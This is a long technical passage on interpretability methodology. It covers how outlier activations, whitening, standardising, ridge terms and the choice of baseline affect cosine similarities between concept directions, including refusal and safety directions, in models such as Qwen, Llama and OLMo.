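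Differences in prompt length could give two concept directions a large shared component. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first token's activation has a value of −9,057 in coordinate 458. Averaging over all the tokens of a prompt therefore adds about −181 to that coordinate for a 50-token prompt and −91 for a 100-token prompt. If the positive prompts have 100 tokens and the negative prompts 50 in two datasets, both difference directions gain about 90 in that coordinate, whatever the concepts are. That gain is more than twice the typical norm of a whole activation in the Qwen model that Sadeghi and Becker studied. Leaving out the first token, or using only the last tokens as Siu and colleagues do, avoids this particular problem.

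### Measurements in four recent models

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measures how much outliers affect a baseline for concept directions. It is a single-author preprint about one research programme, on how models represent refusal and moral judgment. It covers four models, but most of the findings come from one or two of them.

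For the baseline, Reblitz-Richardson drew random vectors from a normal distribution with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of real activations, computed the cosines between them and took the 95th percentile. A cosine between two concept directions would have to exceed this value to stand out. The table gives the results with the participation ratio before and after standardising, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation.

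| Model | Largest coordinate's share of variance | 95th percentile of chance cosines | Participation ratio, raw | Participation ratio, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 0.26 | 43 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.90 | 1.5 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 0.995 | 1.0 | 39 |

The largest coordinates are 788 in Llama and 458 in Qwen, the same ones in which Raman and colleagues found the largest massive activations.

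In Qwen, the difference directions for morality and ethics had a cosine of 0.90. In a 3,584-dimensional isotropic space, this would be more than 50 standard deviations from zero. But 5% of covariance-matched draws exceed 0.995, so 0.90 is unremarkable by that comparison. The two directions may well share a good deal, since morality and ethics are closely related, but the raw cosine can't show that.

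Reblitz-Richardson attributes the low participation ratios to one coordinate that holds nearly all the variance, but the shares in the table are too small for that. If coordinate 788 held 32% of Llama's variance and the rest were spread thinly, the participation ratio would be about 10 and the 95th percentile about 0.5. In Qwen, a 59% share would give about 2.9 and 0.74. The measured values fit better if several outlier coordinates vary together along a single axis. A participation ratio of 1.5 implies that about 82% of the variance lies along one axis, and random draws from such a distribution have a 95th percentile of about 0.9, as measured. Raman and colleagues' second outlier coordinates, 1384 in Llama and 2570 in Qwen, are plausible candidates. Deleting only the largest coordinate could therefore leave much of the problem.

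The results also depend on which tokens the activations come from. For Qwen, Reblitz-Richardson reports a participation ratio of 1.0 in the table's setting, but 33 to 42 on the request's own tokens in a separate sample of 240 texts. The difference presumably comes from the choice of texts, tokens or layer. Perhaps only the table's setting included first tokens, since variation in their weight would spread the activations along a single axis.

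Researchers often extract refusal directions at the end of the prompt, where chat models receive special tokens that mark the start of the reply. The raw participation ratio at this position was 14.7 in OLMo, 10.2 in Llama, 8.6 in Qwen and 9.4 in GPT-OSS-20B, the fourth model. Outliers do not explain these low values. In OLMo, the largest coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance, and standardising raises the participation ratio only to 20.3. The activations vary along few axes at this position, probably because the same token ends every prompt. The typical chance cosine is therefore 0.26 in OLMo, 0.31 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen.

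Baseline cosines can differ considerably between two positions in the same layer of a model. Chance cosines are larger at the end of the prompt in OLMo, which has no large outliers, and at the tokens with outliers in Qwen and Llama.

A baseline can be so high that even directions known to be related do not exceed it. Reblitz-Richardson took directions from several morality datasets in OLMo, projected each onto the space spanned by the others, and used the length of the projection to measure agreement. At the end of the prompt, the moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. A low score for another direction at this position would therefore not be evidence that it is unrelated to morality. Reblitz-Richardson calls such a position invalid for this test. In GPT-OSS, the moral directions scored higher than random ones (0.53 against 0.48), despite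 the low participation ratio.

Reblitz-Richardson also compared the refusal direction with a direction for moral judgment at this position. The cosine between the two was about 0.10 or less in OLMo, 0.32 in Qwen and 0.08 in Llama, against 95th percentiles of 0.41, 0.42 and 0.51. Reblitz-Richardson interprets such low values as a sign that the model actively keeps the two directions apart. They are weak evidence for that because, with the participation ratios above, roughly 30% of unrelated pairs in OLMo, 65% in Qwen and 20% in Llama would have cosines at least this close to zero.

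### Choosing a baseline from the data

Covariance-matched draws are one of several baselines that researchers build from their own activations. Each baseline keeps some properties of the data and destroys others, so a cosine can be unusual relative to one baseline and ordinary relative to another.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance-matched draws | Variances and correlations of the coordinates | Labels, and any shape that a normal distribution lacks |
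| Draws inside the top principal components | The subspace where activations vary most | Labels, and the differences in variance within that subspace |
| Shuffled labels | The texts and the whole extraction procedure | Every systematic difference between the two groups |
| Sign flips of paired differences | The pairs and the axes along which they differ | The consistent orientation from negative to positive |
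| Unrelated concepts | The template, the token position and the extraction procedure | The concept of interest |

Covariance-matched draws are a poor baseline when one axis dominates, as in Qwen, because their cosines are then so large that almost no measured cosine can exceed the baseline. They can also give too low a baseline if $\Sigma$ comes from the wrong activations. In OLMo, estimating $\Sigma$ from ordinary web text would give a much lower baseline than estimating it from the end-of-prompt tokens where the concept directions were measured.

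A baseline of random vectors drawn from the top principal components depends on how many components the researcher keeps. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) kept eight and compared 320 draws with a difference direction from Qwen3-14B, computed from 128 pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.338, compared with 0.014 for isotropic draws. A random unit vector in an eight-dimensional subspace has a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.354, with any vector inside the subspace, so the measured value implies that about 91% of the difference direction's squared length lay in those eight components. For a direction with only 10% of its squared length there, the same baseline would give a typical cosine of 0.11. A concept direction that lies mostly outside the top components can therefore easily exceed this baseline, whether or not its overlap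 with another concept is meaningful.

Fitting a baseline direction to shuffled labels can reveal effects of the extraction procedure that a random direction misses. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gives an example, although the study measures the effect of an intervention and not a cosine. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction using the named option as the label, then edited the activations along it while the model explained its answer. In the strongest case, the edit had a larger effect in all three runs than one along a random direction matched to the activations' geometry. But a direction fitted to shuffled labels by the same procedure reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The procedure itself favoured directions with a large effect, which the random direction did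 not reveal.

Shuffling labels adds less for difference directions. By the central limit theorem, shuffled labels and covariance-matched draws give nearly the same baseline, so a dominant axis is a problem for both. Shuffling also leaves the concept in the data. If the contrast between the two groups accounts for a quarter of the total variance, a shuffled direction has a typical cosine of about 0.5 with the real one. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and confounds such as prompt length, so a cosine that comes entirely from length can still exceed the baseline.

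Sign flips can make the baseline extremely wide. For each pair $i$, let $d_i$ be the activation of the positive example minus that of the negative one. Luo and colleagues randomly reversed the sign of each $d_i$ and averaged the results again. In the Qwen3-14B data, the cosines between these averages and the original direction had a standard deviation of 0.577, and 25.3% of them exceeded 0.5. To explain the spread they derive the approximation

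$$\mathrm{sd}(\cos) \approx A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i\cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\|d_i\|)},$$

where $u$ is the original direction scaled to length 1 and rms is the root mean square over pairs. The numerator measures how much of a typical difference lies along $u$, and the denominator measures its full length. Flipping the signs makes the average shorter by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pairs, but along $u$ and overall alike, so the factor cancels. More pairs therefore don't make the baseline narrower. $A$ was 0.606 here, close to the measured 0.577. Across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, all from two related Qwen series, the simulated standard deviation ranged from 0.440 to 0.921.

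If every pair differed in exactly the same way, $A$ would be 1 and every flipped average would point along $u$ or directly opposite. The flipped averages would be much shorter than the original, but cosine ignores length, so the most consistent concept direction possible would have the widest baseline. For the same reason, the sign-flip test that Huang and colleagues used for retrievers becomes harder to pass as the displacements align more closely with a single axis. A cosine that passes is strong evidence of a consistent orientation, but one that fails may still reflect a real overlap.

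Luo and colleagues emphasise that the randomisation test remains valid when the baseline is wide, but a wide baseline limits which alternatives the test can tell apart. They recommend publishing $A$ and the distribution of cosines with any such comparison. In a later experiment they used balanced flips, with eight positive and eight negative signs in each block of 16 pairs. The signs sum to zero, so the part that all the differences share cancels exactly and only the variation between pairs remains. This removes the problem in the extreme case above, but does not remove it entirely, because pairs can still differ in how far they move along the same axis.

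Directions for unrelated concepts are the only baseline in the table that keeps artefacts of the prompts, provided that the datasets share them. If the refusal prompts use one template and the prompts for the comparison concepts use another, the baseline will be too low. Choosing the concepts also requires judgment. Directions for honesty and kindness might overlap because both separate good behaviour from bad, and whether this overlap belongs in the baseline depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Ten concepts give only 45 pairs, which is too few to estimate the 99th percentile, and one odd direction affects nine of those pairs.

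None of these baselines shows by itself whether a comparison could have detected a real relationship. Reblitz-Richardson's check with moral directions helps by adding pairs that ought to agree. If the cosine between two directions for the same concept, extracted from different datasets, does not exceed the baseline at some layer and position, then a low cosine between two other directions there is weak evidence that their concepts are unrelated.

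## How centring, standardising and whitening change the cosine

Researchers often transform activations before comparing directions, which can change a cosine from nearly 1 to 0. An example with two coordinates shows how this happens.

### A worked example

Suppose that the two coordinates of an activation are uncorrelated, with variance 100 in the first and 1 in the second, so that $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$. Two concepts have the difference directions $v_1 = (10, 1)$ and $v_2 = (10, -1)$. Their raw cosine is

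$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{10\cdot 10 - 1\cdot 1}{10^2 + 1^2} = \frac{99}{101} = 0.98 .$$

Whitening multiplies every activation by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. Here it divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The difference directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0.

Linear discriminant analysis gives the matching probe directions as $w = \Sigma^{-1}v$, so $w_1 = (0.1, 1)$ and $w_2 = (0.1, -1)$. Their raw cosine is $(0.01 - 1)/(0.01 + 1) = -0.98$.

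The same two concepts in the same data therefore look nearly identical, unrelated or nearly opposite, depending on the choice of vector and space. The raw cosine of 0.98 correctly indicates that both concepts move activations mostly along the first coordinate, but activations vary by about 10 units along that coordinate anyway. Measured in standard deviations, each concept shifts both coordinates by 1, and the two shifts have the same sign in the first coordinate and opposite signs in the second. The probes put most of their weight on the second coordinate, with opposite signs, because a shift of 1 there is as noticeable as a shift of 10 in the first.

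Adding $v_1$ to an activation raises the first probe's score by $w_1\cdot v_1 = 1 + 1 = 2$ but leaves the second probe's score unchanged, because $w_2\cdot v_1 = 1 - 1 = 0$. A reader would not expect this from a cosine of 0.98 or −0.98.

Whitening can increase the absolute value of a cosine. In the same space, the difference directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a raw cosine of 0. After whitening they become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), with a cosine of −0.98.

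### Why the two kinds of direction change in opposite ways

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, set out the rules for a general change of coordinates $h' = Ah + t$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $t$ a constant vector. The constant $t$ cancels in a difference direction, so

$$v' = Av .$$

A probe must give each text the same score in the new coordinates as in the old ones. This requires

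$$w' = A^{-\top}w, \qquad b' = b - w'\cdot t ,$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $A$. If $A$ divides a coordinate by 10, the difference direction's entry shrinks tenfold and the probe's entry grows tenfold.

Adding $v$ to an activation changes the probe's score by $w\cdot v$, which is the same in all coordinates because $A^{-\top}$ and $A$ cancel. The cosine divides this product by the lengths of $w$ and $v$, which can change. It is guaranteed to stay the same only if $A$ is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with one scaling factor for all coordinates.

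Probe directions and difference directions are both lists of $d$ numbers, and papers routinely compute cosines between them. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can convert one kind into the other consistently under every linear change of coordinates, unless it uses further information such as an inner product. An inner product is a rule $u^\top M v$ that defines lengths and angles; the ordinary dot product has $M = I$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ can supply that information because it changes with the coordinates. Under a change of coordinates $A$, $\Sigma$ becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$ and a probe direction $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$, so $\Sigma w$ becomes $A\Sigma A^\top A^{-\top}w = A(\Sigma w)$, as a difference direction would. This is why the correction of Haufe and colleagues, who multiply a probe direction by the covariance, works in any units.

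The rule for probes converts an existing probe to new coordinates, but retraining in those coordinates can give a different probe. Most researchers train probes with a penalty on the squared length of $w$, and, as Yao and colleagues note, only changes of coordinates that preserve length leave that penalty unchanged. Standardising the activations before training therefore produces a different classifier, because it changes how strongly the penalty discourages weights on low-variance coordinates.

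### The covariance-weighted cosine

The natural way to compare two probes is to ask how similarly they score the same texts. The scores are $s_1 = w_1\cdot h + b_1$ and $s_2 = w_2\cdot h + b_2$. Over texts with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, their covariance is $w_1^\top\Sigma w_2$ and their variances are $w_1^\top\Sigma w_1$ and $w_2^\top\Sigma w_2$. The correlation between the scores is therefore

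$$\cos_\Sigma(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2}} ,$$

which is the covariance-weighted cosine. The offsets drop out, as they do from any correlation.

In the worked example, the numerator is $100\cdot 0.1\cdot 0.1 - 1 = 0$, so the two probes' scores are uncorrelated, and neither helps predict the other linearly. The raw cosine of −0.98 wrongly suggests that a text with a high score on one probe has a low score on the other.

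The value also equals the whitened cosine of the matching difference directions. Substituting $v = \Sigma w$ gives

$$v_1^\top\Sigma^{-1}v_2 = w_1^\top\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma\,w_2 = w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_2 ,$$

and the same holds for the lengths. A whitened cosine between two difference directions is thus the correlation between the scores of the best linear probes for the two concepts. It is easier to interpret in this form than as an angle in a transformed space.

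The covariance-weighted cosine of two probes exactly equals the whitened cosine of their difference directions only when the same $\Sigma$ is used to compute both probes and to weight the cosine. Probes trained on different datasets each reflect the covariance of their own texts, and a penalty in training moves them further from $\Sigma^{-1}v$. The covariance-weighted cosine is still the correlation between the probes' scores, but it may differ from the whitened cosine.

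The matrix in the middle of the formula must also match the kind of direction. It should be $\Sigma^{-1}$ for difference directions and $\Sigma$ for probe directions. Using $\Sigma^{-1}$ for the probes in the worked example would give −0.9998, which is further from 0 than the raw value. If a paper reports a "whitened cosine" without naming the kind of direction, readers can't tell whether it used the right matrix.

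### What centring and standardising do

Subtracting the mean activation is a change of coordinates with $A = I$. It does not change a difference direction, or the weights of a probe if the probe has an offset that is not penalised in training, because the offset compensates for the shift. A probe without an offset has to separate the classes with a boundary through the origin, so moving the origin changes its weights. Centring also changes principal components, because without it the first component points roughly towards the mean activation whenever the mean is large.

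Centring also matters for whitening. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, defines the covariance matrix as the average of $hh^\top$, which is correct only if the mean is zero. Otherwise this average is $\Sigma + \mu\mu^\top$, where $\mu$ is the mean, and whitening with it also shrinks components along the mean. If the activations in the worked example had the mean (0, 10), the matrix would be diag(100, 101). This is almost a multiple of the identity, so whitening with it would leave the cosine at its raw value of 0.98.

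Standardising does the same as whitening when the coordinates are uncorrelated, as in the worked example. Suppose, however, that we rotate the whole example by 45 degrees. The covariance matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 50.5 & 49.5 \\ 49.5 & 50.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and both coordinates have a standard deviation of 7.1. Standardising divides them by the same number and leaves the cosine at 0.98, while whitening still gives 0. Standardising is therefore a good remedy for a few outlier coordinates and a weak one for directions of high variance that are spread over many coordinates. The end-of-prompt activations in OLMo are an example of the latter, since standardising barely raised their participation ratio.

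Its advantage is that it requires only $d$ variances, which a few hundred texts can estimate fairly well. Whitening requires the full matrix.

### Whether cosines are arbitrary

If a change of coordinates can alter a cosine so much, it matters whether the model's own coordinates deserve special status. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) argued that for some models they do not, in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied linear recommender systems, which predict the items a user will choose. The data are a matrix $X$ with a row for each user and a column for each item, and training finds two matrices $A$ and $B$ such that $XAB^\top$ approximates $X$. The rows of $B$ are the item vectors, and practitioners use cosines between them to find similar items.

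One common training objective is

$$\min_{A,B}\ \|X - XAB^\top\|^2 + \lambda\|AB^\top\|^2 .$$

The model's predictions depend on $A$ and $B$ only through their product. Multiplying each column of $A$ by a nonzero number and dividing the matching column of $B$ by the same number leaves the product unchanged but changes the cosines between items. Steck and colleagues found that when $A$ and $B$ have as many columns as there are items, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. Other rescalings give quite different similarities from the same trained model.

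A second objective penalises the sizes of $XA$ and $B$ separately, which fixes the scaling and makes the cosines unique. The paper leaves open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, the similarities differed greatly between the two objectives and between three reasonable rescalings of the first objective's solution.

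Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to the training objective, not the cosine. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, a rescaling is generally ruled out because it would change some of those lengths. Bouhsine's proof overlooks some exceptions, such as the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), which can keep length 1 under many rescalings of the two coordinates. The conclusion still holds when there are many items pointing in varied directions. Contrastive models that compute their loss on normalised vectors, such as the image-text model CLIP, meet this length condition.

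The defence helps little with concept directions, because researchers compute them after training, and language models are not trained to make the cosine between, for example, a truth direction and a refusal direction meaningful. Bouhsine concedes that normalising vectors after training does not fix the problem, and that the effective scaling inside deep networks is opaque.

### How far the argument reaches the residual stream

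Cain tested the argument on small neural networks by inserting an invertible matrix after a hidden layer and its inverse before the classifier. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the predictions did not change, but the cosines between hidden activations changed by 0.13 on average, and so did about 28% of nearest neighbours. In an image classifier, the cosines changed by 0.05 on average. Cain concludes that researchers should either use quantities that such transformations preserve or justify their choice of coordinates, such as whitened ones. Cain leaves residual pathways and normalisation layers for future work.

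Normalisation layers limit which changes of basis leave a model's predictions unchanged. Without them, one could multiply everything that writes to the residual stream by any invertible matrix $A$ and everything that reads from it by $A^{-1}$, and no prediction would change. Llama and Qwen models, however, divide the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, which is proportional to its length, before each attention and feed-forward part reads it. A general $A$ does not change the length of every activation $h$ by the same factor, so no adjustment of the weights can compensate. The weights can compensate for rotations, reflections and a uniform scaling, which are exactly the changes that preserve cosines. Among transformers of this design with the same linear structure, the raw cosine is therefore not arbitrary in the sense of Steck and colleagues.

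GPT-2 is a slight exception because its normalisation first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which deletes the component along (1, 1, …, 1). Stretching the residual stream along that axis would change cosines but not the output, so it makes sense to remove this component before comparing directions in GPT-2.

Training narrows the choice further. Weight decay penalises large weights in the reading and writing matrices separately, much like Steck and colleagues' second objective. The usual optimiser, Adam, scales each weight's update by that weight's own gradient history, so even a rotation of the stream would change the course of training. This may partly explain why outliers sit in single coordinates. These constraints mean that two researchers with the same model will compute the same dot product, but they don't imply that it measures anything about concepts.

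The freedom is much greater inside attention heads. Queries and keys are projections of the residual stream, and a head uses only the dot products between them. Multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves these products unchanged. (Many recent models also rotate queries and keys according to token position, which reduces this freedom but does not remove it.) Yao and colleagues point out that the cosine between two keys therefore depends on the particular weights and is not determined by the function the model computes. KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding tokens whose keys have high cosines with others, could discard different tokens in two models with identical outputs. The transformation does not change the residual stream, so it is no objection to cosines measured there.

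Yao and colleagues also address the objection that researchers study one particular trained model, and that its geometry is a fact about that model. They agree, but argue that anyone who generalises from that geometry should show that it is stable across training runs. The demand is reasonable, but meeting it is expensive for large models.

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger version of the arbitrariness claim. It describes everything after a layer as a function $f(h)$, then replaces the activation $h$ with $z = Ah$ and the function with $f(A^{-1}z)$. The output stays the same for every network and every invertible $A$. But the rewritten function is usually not a transformer of the same design, because it has to undo $A$ before it can normalise. The argument therefore shows that the dot product needs a justification, but not that the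 model treats all inner products alike.

### The causal inner product

One possible justification is that an inner product should make unrelated concepts perpendicular. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) proposed the causal inner product on this basis. This inner product concerns the last step of a language model, where the probability of the next token $y$ in context $x$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))$. Here $\lambda(x)$ is the final vector for the context, and $\gamma(y)$ is the unembedding vector, a fixed vector that the model stores for each token in its vocabulary. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) explains that replacing $\gamma(y)$ with $A(\gamma(y) - \gamma_0)$ and $\lambda(x)$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$ leaves all probabilities unchanged for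 any invertible $A$ and any constant $\gamma_0$. Something other than these probabilities therefore has to fix the geometry.

Park, Choe and Veitch use causal separability. Two concepts are causally separable if one can change either without affecting the other. Whether a word is English or French, for instance, is separable from whether it refers to a man or a woman. They require separable concepts to be perpendicular and arrive at

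$$\langle \gamma, \gamma'\rangle_C = \gamma^\top\,\Sigma_\gamma^{-1}\,\gamma' ,$$

where $\Sigma_\gamma$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. This is ordinary whitening with the vocabulary in place of a set of texts.

The identity from the worked example implies that two difference directions are perpendicular after whitening exactly when the matching probes have uncorrelated scores. The formula therefore makes separable concepts perpendicular only if their scores are uncorrelated over the vocabulary, with each token counted once regardless of how often people use it. Causal separability alone doesn't guarantee this. Formality and language are separable, but if the vocabulary contains mostly formal French words and many informal English ones, the two scores will be correlated.

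In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the causal inner product to 28 language contrasts, such as English to French, and three other concepts in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen3-4B. Each direction is the average difference between the unembedding vectors of translated word pairs. Most contrasts that don't share a language were nearly perpendicular. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening alone can produce this result in a high-dimensional space, so they base their conclusions on the exceptions, which follow known relationships between languages.

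Whitened cosines between unrelated directions are typically about 0.02 in Qwen3-4B's 2,560 dimensions, so near-zero values are expected whether or not the model separates the concepts. A clearly nonzero value is more informative, but contrasts that share a language have a different baseline. If the vectors for English, French and German were perpendicular and equally long, the English-to-French and English-to-German directions would still have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract English. The same applies to concept directions that share a set of neutral examples, and whitening does not remove this effect.

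### An inner product for intermediate layers

The causal inner product comes from the vocabulary, so it says little about layer 15. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, propose an atomic inner product for intermediate activations. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few vectors from a fixed set, the atoms, and look for an inner product $u^\top S v$ under which different atoms are perpendicular and equally long. If the atoms are the columns of a matrix $D$ and there are as many atoms as dimensions, the requirement is $D^\top S D = c^2 I$, where $c$ is the common length. The solution is

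$$S = c^2\,(DD^\top)^{-1} .$$

The atomic inner product is closely related to whitening with $\Sigma$. If an activation is $D\delta$, where the coefficients $\delta$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then $\Sigma$ is proportional to $DD^\top$ and the two methods give the same cosines. They differ when the model uses some atoms more often or more strongly than others, because $DD^\top$ weights all atoms equally, while $\Sigma$ weights each atom by the variance of its coefficient.

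The definition is somewhat circular, because the inner product depends on the candidate atoms. With as many atoms as dimensions, any linearly independent set is perpendicular under its own atomic inner product, so perpendicularity cannot show that a researcher has found the right atoms. With more atoms than dimensions, the atoms cannot all be exactly perpendicular, and Hu and colleagues require only that their inner products be small. This requirement is a partial test of the candidate atoms.

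As evidence for the atomic inner product, *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* reports that angles between pairs of activations in GPT, Pythia, Llama and Gemma models are centred at 90 degrees under that inner product, but away from 90 degrees under the ordinary dot product. Subtracting the mean activation should also bring the average angle close to 90 degrees, so this result doesn't favour the atomic inner product over simpler corrections. The paper's language-model activations also come from the output of the feed-forward layers, whereas most concept directions come from the residual stream.

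### Choosing the texts for Σ

A whitened cosine depends on the texts used to estimate $\Sigma$. For the two probes from the worked example, (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), the covariance-weighted cosine is $(1 - 9)/(1 + 9) = -0.8$ on texts where the second coordinate has a variance of 9 instead of 1, and 0.82 on texts where that variance is 0.1. The probes are the same, but the correlation between their scores changes with the texts. $\Sigma$ should therefore be estimated on texts from the setting that the claim is about, at the same layer and token position as the directions.

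It also matters whether those texts contain the concepts themselves. Mixing examples with and without a concept adds variance along its difference direction, and whitening then shrinks that direction. Let $c$ be the whitened cosine computed with the covariance within classes, and let the two classes of the first concept be equally common and $\delta$ standard deviations apart along the best probe. Including the contrast between the classes changes the cosine to

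$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\delta^2(1 - c^2)}} .$$

For classes four standard deviations apart, a cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.25. The 0.5 measures how the scores covary among texts that agree on the concept, while the 0.25 measures how they covary in the mixture of classes. Papers rarely specify which of the two they mean.

### Too few texts, and the ridge term

Estimating $\Sigma$ well enough to invert it takes many texts. Suppose the true covariance is the identity and a researcher uses twice as many texts as there are dimensions (8,192 texts for a 4,096-dimensional model). By a standard result on random matrices, the estimated variances along the principal axes range from about 0.09 to 2.9, although every true value is 1. Whitening then magnifies the directions that happened to vary least in the sample. With ten times as many texts as dimensions, the range is still 0.47 to 1.73.

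With fewer texts than dimensions, researchers usually add a constant to the diagonal, as Sadeghi and Becker did. With this constant, the ridge term $\rho$, the whitened cosine is

$$\cos_\rho(v_1, v_2) = \frac{v_1^\top(\Sigma + \rho I)^{-1}v_2}{\sqrt{v_1^\top(\Sigma + \rho I)^{-1}v_1}\,\sqrt{v_2^\top(\Sigma + \rho I)^{-1}v_2}} .$$

In the worked example, increasing $\rho$ moves the answer from 0 almost to the raw cosine of 0.98:

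| Ridge term ρ | Whitened cosine of (10, 1) and (10, −1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

The effect of $\rho$ depends on its size relative to the variances. Given the per-coordinate variances that Sadeghi and Becker measured, a ridge of 0.001 would be about a tenth of the average variance in LLaMA-3.1-8B and less than a millionth of it in Gemma-3-12B.

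A very small ridge causes a different problem when texts are scarce. Directions in which the sample doesn't vary have an estimated variance of 0, so they receive the weight $1/\rho$. Suppose 99% of a difference direction's squared length lies in directions with an estimated variance of 1, and the other 1% lies in directions in which the sample doesn't vary. With $\rho = 0.001$, the 99% contributes about 0.99 to the whitened squared length and the 1% contributes $0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$, which is 91% of the total. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the whitened cosine approaches the raw cosine between the parts of the two difference directions that lie where the sample doesn't vary.

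### Whitened cosines layer by layer

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) uses whitened cosines in this regime. The paper studies why fine-tuning a model on harmless reasoning data, such as worked mathematics problems, can make it more willing to fulfil harmful requests. Its safety direction is the mean difference between refusing and complying with 520 harmful prompts. Its reasoning direction is the difference between correct reference solutions and the model's own incorrect ones, averaged over four benchmarks. Both directions are computed from activations at the last token of the whole conversation.

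For whitening, they estimate $\Sigma$ at each layer from 600 prompts, half of them harmful, and add a ridge of 0.001. The table shows the whitened cosine between the two directions at selected layers of two Qwen2.5 models.

| Layer | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.471 | +0.264 |
| 4 | +0.138 | −0.015 |
| 10 | −0.013 | −0.101 |
| 20 | −0.092 | −0.305 |
| 26 | −0.164 | −0.747 |
| Last (35 and 27) | −0.034 | −0.708 |

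The cosine is negative in every layer from 10 onward in the smaller model and from 4 onward in the larger one. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that improving reasoning moves activations away from safe behaviour. They describe the cosine's magnitude as modest, about 0.13 on average. This matches the values for the smaller model, but those for the larger model average 0.22.

It is hard to know how much of this result to attribute to the concepts. The paper gives hidden sizes of 2,048 and 3,584. Six hundred centred activations span at most 599 dimensions, so in the larger model at least 2,985 directions have an estimated variance of 0 and receive a weight of 1,000. The covariance also comes from the ends of prompts, while the concept directions come from the ends of responses, where activations probably vary in ways that the prompts don't show. The value of −0.747 may largely be the cosine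 between the parts of the two concept directions that lie outside the span of the prompt activations. Repeating the calculation with ridges of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 would be a quick check, as would applying the same whitening to directions from shuffled labels.

The agreement in sign across layers is weaker evidence than it seems, because each layer passes most of its residual stream on to the next. Whitening also doesn't remove confounds. The correct solutions are reference texts and the incorrect ones are the model's own writing, so the reasoning direction partly reflects who wrote the text.

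The whitened cosine also does not measure the movement that Zhu and colleagues describe. If fine-tuning moves activations one unit along the reasoning direction, their projection onto the safety direction changes by the raw cosine between the two, which can differ from the whitened cosine in size and even in sign. Zhu and colleagues also measure the movement directly, by projecting the change in activations onto the safety direction in the layers they consider most relevant to refusal. In the larger model, the projection was negative in all five of those layers, averaging −7.08. In the smaller model, its sign varied and its average was close to 0, although the whitened cosine was negative in each of those layers. The direct measurement is better evidence for their purpose, and it supports the account in only one of the two models.

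### Ways around the inverse

A researcher who needs a whitened cosine from a few hundred texts can set the ridge relative to the average variance per coordinate and report the cosine for several ridge values spanning a factor of 100 or more. If the sign or rough size of the cosine depends on the ridge, the data do not determine the answer. The researcher can also keep only as many leading principal components as the texts can support, and whiten within them. This makes it explicit which directions are left out, but discards any part of a concept that lies in them.

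Comparing probe directions is easier, because the covariance-weighted cosine contains $\Sigma$ and not its inverse. One can estimate it without building the matrix, by running both probes on texts that neither was trained on and computing the correlation between their scores. With 600 texts the standard error is about 0.04 when the true correlation is near 0, whether the model has 2,000 dimensions or 8,000. Fitting the probes from few examples still requires a ridge penalty, and its strength affects the weights, but the comparison doesn't require a second one.

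## Repeated estimation of the same direction

A concept direction comes from a finite set of texts, and a different set would give a somewhat different direction. If a researcher extracts a truth direction twice, from separate texts, the cosine between the results is below 1 even though the concept, model and method are the same. When repeated estimates of each of two concepts have a low cosine with one another, the cosine between the two concepts' directions will rarely be high.

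The usual measure is split-half agreement. The researcher randomly divides the texts into two halves, extracts a direction from each half and computes the cosine between the two directions, often averaging over many random splits.

### How sampling noise lowers the cosine

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) gives a formula for the split-half agreement of difference directions. The paper is a single-author preprint, but the derivation is short enough to check by hand.

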